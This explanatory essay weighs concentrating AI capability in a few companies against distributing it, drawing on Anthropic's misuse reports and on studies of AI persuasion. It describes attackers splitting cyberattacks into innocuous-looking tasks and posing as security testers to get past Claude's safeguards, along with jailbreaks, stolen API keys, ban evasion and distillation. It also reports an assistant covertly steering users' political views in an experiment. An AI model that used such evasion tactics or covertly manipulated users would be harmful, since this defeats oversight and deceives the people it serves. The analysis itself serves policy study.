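# The National Security Case for Concentrating AI Capability and the Case for Distributing It

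## The two arguments and their premises

The debate over concentrating or distributing artificial intelligence (AI) is about who should be able to use, run and change the most powerful AI models, and how that choice affects a country's security. The argument for concentration is that a state can oversee a few holders of these models and, through them, limit disinformation, cyberattacks and biological attacks. The argument for distribution is that a nation is as strong as its citizens' capacity to create economic value, so a government that keeps capable AI from its citizens weakens the country it means to protect.

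*Concentrated capability* means that a few companies or agencies hold the most capable models and decide who may use them. *Distributed capability* means that many people and organisations can use, adapt and run capable AI without needing one holder's permission. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as one company holding a model that half the country uses.

### Closed and open-weight models

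An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a request into an answer. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people reach the model through an app or a programming interface, which accepts requests from other software. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) noted in September in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are two examples.

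The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers, sets out seven grades of release, from models that no outsider can access to models published with their data and code and no restrictions on use. Four of the seven count as closed, including one in which customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving its weights. A model can also be open-weight without being open source. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence.

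A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, whose acknowledgment is somewhat more credible because it publishes the GLM models itself.

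### Access, control, ownership and oversight

Discussions of who "has" AI conflate four things. Access is being able to use a model. Control is being able to run, change or withdraw it. Ownership is holding the legal rights to it, including the rights to set licence terms and take the profits. Oversight is being able to see how people use a model and to refuse or stop a use, and being accountable to someone for doing so. The example of two hospitals shows that an organisation can have some of these without the others.

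Boston Children's Hospital is one of several American hospitals that rent AI through ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product OpenAI (2026) announced in January. The hospital decides which staff may do what, gets audit logs, can hold its own encryption keys, and has OpenAI's commitment not to train models on its content. It therefore has considerable control over its data and staff, but none over the model, which OpenAI can change or withdraw. Another developer, Anthropic, withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026 to comply with a government order described in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

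In March 2025, the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, launched a platform built on a Llama model with 90 billion weights, which it runs on its own server with a single AI chip. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, counted 322 registered users and put the cost at about €150 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly ten times what cloud providers charge. They think institutions may accept the higher price for data sovereignty and independence from outside providers.

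Open-weight models can also be of lower quality than closed ones. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* compared how well models spot the findings that a radiology report rules out, and the open-weight models did worse than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3 Chat.

Magdeburg controls its copy of the model. It can keep running that copy whatever Meta does next, and no outside company sees the prompts. It does not own the model, since Meta's licence still applies. People who run models at home are in the same position. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for these users, found that they value working offline and avoiding silent updates. It also cites earlier critics who argued that open releases rarely spread control over profits or governance.

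Control also comes in degrees. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes one aspect of AI sovereignty as being able to build, deploy and maintain AI without an outside provider's continued cooperation, and cautions that having the weights may not be enough. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that most states can control where a model runs, what data it accesses and what rules govern it, but that almost none can train new models at the leaders' pace.

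When control of a model passes to someone else, so does oversight of its use. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model's host can monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user, or shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer do any of this with that copy. In Magdeburg, most of these powers pass to the hospital, which registers its users and works under data-protection rules, so oversight continues. But the same weights are also available to people who are accountable to no one.

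### The argument for concentration

In numbered form, the case for keeping powerful AI in few hands runs as follows.

- (A1) Broad access to powerful AI lets more people do serious harm.
- (A2) A few holders can be watched, refused and cut off.
- (A3) Those refused cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere.
- (A4) Holders and overseers will use their position properly.
- (A5) Limits cost the nation less than they prevent.

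A1 concerns misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use by a person or state, as distinct from harm that a model causes without being directed to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a version of it in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He said that powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that open weights may raise the risk because guardrails are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that only repeats information available in any library adds very little. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding a small and acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

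A2 depends on there being few firms that build frontier models (the most capable of their time). Because there are few, their work is "relatively legible to the law", as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, without a massive expansion of what the state can do. A government can summon a handful of companies, but not everyone who has a copy of a model file.

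A3 is easy to overlook, but much of the argument depends on it. Substitution means that a refused user switches to another model or tool that does the job well enough. Where substitution is easy, a refusal delays an attacker by only an afternoon. Rivals can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to pass on part of its ability cheaply. A3 does not have to hold absolutely, because getting an equivalent model eight months late still sets an attacker back. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use the time.

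Some supporters of concentration do not take A4 for granted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would reduce the number of frontier development projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It concedes that this would concentrate power further and would need scrutiny by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse. A4 is easy to confuse with A2, which is about whether the state can watch the holders. A4 is about what both the state and the holders do with their power.

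A5 is the premise that the benefits of restricting access outweigh the losses. Amodei calls open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities "a public good", and restricting those would clearly fail A5, so the argument can only apply to the most capable models. A holder can reduce the losses further through tiered access, which gives vetted users, such as security firms, more of a model's dangerous abilities than the public gets.

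The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33% chance. This estimate is crude, since the premises can be partly true and some are surely related, but it shows why the conclusion shouldn't be accepted just because each step sounds likely. The estimate also leaves out a possibility that helps the argument, which is that A3 might be false for one kind of misuse and true for another.

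### The argument for distribution

- (B1) National strength rests on what citizens can produce.
- (B2) What they can produce comes to depend on capable AI.
- (B3) A state that stops needing its citizens' output invests less in them.
- (B4) Broad access need not bring catastrophic misuse.

If all four premises hold, a government that keeps capable AI from its people weakens the nation, and it cannot justify doing so by claiming that letting them have it would have led to disaster.

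B2 depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary work across an economy. Even a very capable model doesn't raise a factory's output until the factory uses it. The premise is that as AI spreads, firms and workers without capable AI fall behind those who have it, as firms without electricity once did.

B3 comes from *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter by Andrew Ng, the founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI. The resource curse is the finding, disputed among scholars, that states living off natural resources neglect and repress their people more than other states do. In Ng's account, the ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil, sell it, and pay security forces with the proceeds. Most of the population contributes little to this, so the ruler has little reason to spend on their education or respect their rights. Ng worries that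 AI could put other states in the same position if it does most work better and more cheaply than people do and only a few can use it.

Under B1, a nation's strength depends on its citizens' output, but under B3, the state can manage without that output. If AI does replace the citizens' work, such a state might neglect its people and stay powerful. The two premises are therefore compatible only if we are careful about the period and the meaning of "nation". B1 applies while human work still matters, because withholding AI from workers then weakens the country. If human work later stops mattering, the loss falls on the citizens themselves, and it counts as a national security loss only if "nation" means the citizens and not the government that rules them. Ng writes about human rights, chiefly with less democratic countries in mind, so extending the point to national strength is an added and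 contestable step.

B4 is a modest claim, and it does not contradict A1. More people might be able to do serious harm while defenders use the same tools to stop most of them. Whether defenders succeed depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability available to both sides helps attackers or defenders more. Amodei doubts that the balance favours defenders everywhere. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence against it takes years. He would use testing before release to settle the question.

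### Who holds which view

*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes one camp that wants tight regulation of access to frontier models and another that regards the safety warnings, sincere or not, as a way to restrict competition. Members of the same profession can be found on both sides. An overview by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI on the extreme risks of open-sourcing some future models, and quotes Ng and the AI researcher Yann LeCun on the other side. Some defence analysts also see advantages in open models. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, saw preliminary evidence that they would give the Pentagon more suppliers and let it run AI on its own systems. Both camps include companies with a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to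 closed models, and Amodei has had to deny that he wants open ones banned to protect its business. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. All three signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter against restrictions, as did OpenAI, whose main products are closed. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they do mean, as Asawa and Gonzalez point out about the laboratories, that the people who know most about what these models can do also have a stake in whether access is restricted.

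### Where the conclusions clash

The first argument concludes that a few should hold the most capable models and decide who uses them. The second concludes that citizens should have capable AI to work with. A country could accept both, because the first is about control and the second is about use. Anthropic described one of its closed models as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", all of whom had access to it without controlling it. Much of the public disagreement comes from treating a case for broad access as a case for distributed control. Ng's own remedies, cheaper tools and wider training, are about access. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants advanced security capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse, though he also wants more American open-weight releases.

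So the conclusions conflict only if broad use requires giving up central control, which is an empirical question. The evidence from hospitals is mixed. Grünig and colleagues hold that ChatGPT and many other cloud tools fail a hospital's data-security requirements because they train on what users type in, but Boston Children's has a contract that rules out such training. Law and contracts may therefore be able to remove the obstacle for hospitals. Other uses look harder to serve from someone else's server, such as military systems that must work without a connection, or tools for a language with too few speakers to interest a large company.

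Central control can also prevent broad use if the holder chooses not to serve everyone. Ng observes that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one, and expects AI companies to do no better if many people lose their earning power. If B3 is right, central control has a more serious problem, because citizens whose productivity depends on a permission the state can revoke have less bargaining power than citizens who run their own models. The distribution argument would then require distributing control of the models as well as their use. On the weaker reading, where only output matters, a government could let a few companies hold the models, keep the oversight described in A2, and still get most of the production described in B2.

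## How limiting access makes oversight possible

Premise A2 is that overseers can watch a few holders of powerful AI, refuse them and cut them off. In practice, most of the oversight is done by the companies that hold closed models, which oversee the people who use them. A government that wants to keep a criminal away from a model doesn't have to find the criminal itself if the company can. A2 therefore depends largely on what a company can see and stop on its own servers.

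### Why it helps to have few places to watch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the theory behind the premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as might have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

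His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

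- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

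Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The third feature explains why Bostrom puts so much weight on stopping attacks before they happen. Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10%. In the most extreme form of prevention he describes, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

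Bostrom also suggests a much narrower measure for biology. Instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, a society could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order. Closed AI models allow similar oversight. If a dangerous ability exists only on a few companies' servers, overseers can watch those servers without monitoring most of the population. This gives people who dislike surveillance some reason to favour concentration, though opponents of concentration are usually the ones who bring up surveillance. The approach fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, and Bostrom regards keeping information secret as a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover it.

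### The nuclear analogy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply similar reasoning to AI. The nonproliferation part of their strategy aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, as governments have tried to do with fissile material. It has three layers:

- Compute security treats advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers need licences, inspectors check that chips are where their owners declared them to be, and a chip can disable itself if it crosses the wrong border.
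- Information security protects model weights from terrorists and disloyal staff. The strategy does not try to keep out a superpower's spies, which its authors consider implausible and self-defeating.
- AI security covers refusals, filters and checks on customers' identities.

They also want states to agree not to publish the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills, because nobody could reverse the release.

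The analogy with uranium fits chips fairly well. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark performance. The analogy fits weights badly, because someone who steals a kilogram of uranium has only that kilogram, while someone who steals a set of weights can make any number of copies. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one. The Magdeburg hospital runs its model on a single chip, which no inspector would find suspicious. Tracking chips can therefore help identify who might be training a powerful model, but it is little help in identifying who is using one that somebody else has published. Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret information to a bioweapon "cookbook", which is a better analogy for weights.

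Uranium also has few civilian users, whereas AI has hundreds of millions, so strict controls on AI burden ordinary people more. But the number of players favours concentration. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points out that strategists spent careers looking for a stable nuclear balance between largely two players. Giving everyone the most powerful AI would mean finding a stable balance among 8.3 billion people.

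### What a company can do with a closed model

A company can start by checking who its users are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes asking some individuals for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. The developer of an open-weight model could ask for the same information before allowing a download, but the check would become useless once one person passed the file on.

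A company that runs its model only on its own servers can log and classify requests. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and runs classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. The logs let investigators connect requests that look harmless individually. When people run a model on their own machines, any logs stay with them.

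A company can train a model to decline some requests, or it can block them with a classifier, which is a separate program on its server. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they survive publication until someone removes them, but a person running the model at home can leave out the classifier. The refusals that survive may also be weak. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes in which the safeguards on the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

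If someone misuses a closed model anyway, the company can ban the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects and investigates suspicious activity, identifies who is responsible where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and strengthens its safeguards. It has banned hackers, fraudsters and influence operations. People who run their own copies of an open-weight model have no account for the developer to ban.

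A company can also release a closed model in stages, watching how a small group uses it before giving more people access. Developers of open-weight models can do this only until they publish the weights.

A company that controls access to its model can see how people use it and tell the government what it finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) traces hacking attempts against roughly fifty organisations to a Chinese-speaking group probably living in Changsha. Two members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer could not have seen or reported the attempts.

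As a last resort, the company can withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June 2026 government order, three days after releasing them.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

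The group built software that gave Claude a target and had it search for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. Anthropic estimates the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

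Claude's safeguards missed this at first for two reasons. The operators claimed to be testing defences for cybersecurity firms, a real job that involves many of the same actions. They also divided the attacks into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that each looked legitimate alone. A filter that checks one request at a time is unlikely to catch attacks divided this way. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which shows why a company needs to look across many requests.

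Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But some intrusions had already succeeded, and banning a Claude account doesn't change a stolen password or close a back door in a victim's network. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams.

Monitoring allowed Anthropic to cut off the attackers' access to Claude and help warn the victims, but it did not prevent the first break-ins. A developer with no view of the group's activity could not have done either. We can't infer from this case how often monitoring works, because Anthropic can only report the campaigns it finds, and it does not say how long this one ran before detection. Separately from any oversight, the attackers had to check Claude's output because it sometimes invented results, including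 passwords that didn't work. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

### How the Mythos and Fable tiers work

The espionage case shows how hard it is to tell a security tester from an attacker by their requests. Tiered access adds information about who is making them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations by early June. A week later Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for the public.

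Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

Vetting removes only some of the safeguards. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a vaccine researcher would not also get a hacking tool. Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers on its Enterprise plans can use the model to scan their own code for vulnerabilities,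 and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber-capable models.

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so publishing Fable's weights would in effect publish Mythos too. This kind of tiered access therefore requires a closed model.

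There is some evidence that it works. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Later, Anthropic watched the Chinese developer Zhipu try to distil Fable's cyber abilities, give up, and turn to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because Zhipu judged their safeguards weaker. Fable and Mythos do not appear in the September report's other misuse cases, but those cases cover only December 2025 to August 2026. Fable was released publicly only in June and was offline for part of the time after that.

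The design also harms honest users. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad to release Fable sooner, and at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic has since told scientists that Fable models will keep blocking professional biology and drug-development queries for now. This harm counts against A5, the premise that limits prevent more harm than they cause.

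At first, Anthropic also did not tell users when it downgraded a request because it suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that researchers objected, and that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible two days after launch. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling the hidden restriction on machine-learning research "shockingly hostile". Users noticed this time, but a company that controls the model can give some people worse answers in ways that are hard to detect from outside.

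### How people get around the controls

Some harmful uses are hard to tell from ordinary ones, even with a careful classifier. The September report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of a normal companion app, and the deception was not visible in any single conversation.

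The same biological research can be used for good or harm. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had built its classifier to block help with known biological weapons, so the classifier let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

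Vetting has weak points. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview soon after its release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had guessed the model's location partly from leaked information. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic then revoked the group's access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. The failure was embarrassing because the model was meant only for selected partners, but Anthropic could still cut off access, which it could not have done if the weights had leaked.

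Jailbreaks are another route. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon alerted White House officials to a jailbreak of Fable three days after the launch. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use these jailbreaks widely.

Identity checks fail when somebody uses another person's account. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacker rotated between keys to blend in with the real owners' traffic. Resellers create a similar problem. One account that drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

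Bans often don't last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign it has measured (over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026), lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to another. Well-funded groups can evidently keep replacing the accounts they lose. The controls should work better against people with less money and patience, though the case of a lone hacker with stolen keys suggests they won't always.

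### The privacy cost of logging

The virology platform also hid its activity by using a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of what customers send. Many legitimate organisations want this for confidential work, but it removes the records that investigators need. Anthropic does not allow it for Mythos-class models, even when customers reach them through another company. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the stored data, doesn't train on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A customer who needs to be sure that no outsider can read its prompts still has to choose a weaker model or run one itself.

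Identity checks create another store of sensitive data. The contractor Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes wider concern about vendors accumulating such data, and reports that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face a check.

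Monitoring can even expose people who never chose to use the monitored model. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests included surveillance footage from a user Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and login details for a Russian government database. An American intelligence agency might find this valuable. But the same logs contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of ordinary users, and a company has to know more about such people to get better at spotting misuse.

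### What A2 establishes

A2 holds up as a claim about what is possible. A company with a closed model can see some misuse, refuse it and cut off the people responsible, though often late and sometimes only for a few days. It may not use these powers, because doing so means keeping logs, paying people to investigate them, and acting even when the customer is valuable. In the espionage case, Anthropic made those decisions itself, chose what to share with the authorities, and wrote the account outsiders use to judge its performance. A government could require this work and check that it is done, but there is no guarantee that any government will.

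## Disinformation as the test case

Monitoring a model's users is worthwhile only if it stops misuse that would have done serious harm. Premise A1 is that broad access to powerful AI lets more people do such harm, and disinformation is probably the most common example. OpenAI held back a language model partly because of this concern as early as 2019.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, looking for signs of misuse between releases.

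In November 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so by the autumn OpenAI was withholding very little. Two recent graduates of Brown University had also trained and published their own copy of the full model in August.

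The evidence that this was a false alarm is weak. OpenAI could not see what people did with the versions they downloaded, so it may have missed some misuse. GPT-2's writing also tended to become incoherent after a page or so, and OpenAI was worried about its successors too. Those successors have been in wide use for several years, and researchers have measured how well they change people's minds and observed how propagandists use them.

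### The three stages of an influence operation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, whereas misinformation is false content that people spread without that intent. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion. It may use disinformation, but it can also use true stories and hide who is telling them.

A disinformation operation has to make content, get it in front of people, and change what they think. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides persuasion into a "receive" step and an "accept" step. Limits on AI could work quite differently at each stage.

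AI has made content very cheap to produce. A company with a closed model can refuse to write propaganda and ban people who keep asking for it. But most propaganda only requires a model that can rewrite a news article with a slant, and people have been able to download such models for years.

Spreading disinformation takes accounts with followers, websites that look real, money for advertising, and influencers or journalists who pass a story on. A language model can write the posts and the emails to editors, but it does not provide an audience. Social media companies and news editors have more power over the spread of disinformation than AI companies do.

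The strongest models might matter most for changing minds, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections. If the best models were far more persuasive than the ones anyone can download, keeping them from propagandists could be very valuable.

### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

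The average set-up moved people about 9 points towards the model's side. Talking with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The results give less support for limiting the strongest models. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. Further training after the main run mattered more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompts raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than half a point.

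Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a small open-weight model could be as persuasive as larger models. They had a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which can run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, which they had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would persuade the person most, and the system sent that one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

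This is the most important result for A1, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A propagandist would need the same access or an equally good open-weight model, plus tens of thousands of conversations to train it on. A state could presumably manage this, but a lone troll would find it harder. Even without the second model, the small Llama had about two-thirds of the effect.

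The experiments also suggest why cheap models persuade so well. The most persuasive set-ups made the most checkable claims, though those claims tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A company that blocked only false claims would therefore still let a propagandist use most of this method.

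#### Models against expert persuaders

Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared closed models from four companies with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

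The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Coaching 43 of the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Any model that runs on decent hardware can write quickly, so this advantage is probably not limited to frontier models, although the study did not test open-weight models.

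Most of the effect also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions about election candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Smithsonian Magazine described an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign in which voters chatted with a bot for about six minutes. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. Even so, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them generally more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

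#### Conspiracy theories and refusals

Models can promote falsehoods as well as policies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. Later corrections reversed the effect.

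This study provides the best evidence that limits can work at the persuasion stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies, and telling models to give only accurate information made those that did comply much less effective at promoting them. Both limits protect people who use a company's chatbot, but they do not stop a propagandist who runs an open-weight model.

### How often people listen

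The people in these experiments had agreed, usually for money, to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to this. They built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks.

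After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers split the voters into three groups. In the first, the assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second, a control group, used an unmodified assistant. The third did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero but was still only about a tenth of the open conversation's.

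The main difficulty was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, the assistant had raised basic income with only a third of the people it was meant to persuade, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% of the group still had not encountered the argument. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because money and work come up often. Abortion, by contrast, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

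The argument's rarity was only part of the explanation. Even among people who encountered it, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. People in the covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment imitates a company that secretly steers its own customers, which is a danger of concentrated capability more than of distributed capability. A foreign operation with fake accounts is at a disadvantage because it doesn't control an assistant that people already use. However, the voters knew they were in a study, and the assistant's instructions were deliberately mild. A company that trained a model to persuade, instead of only instructing it, might have a larger effect.

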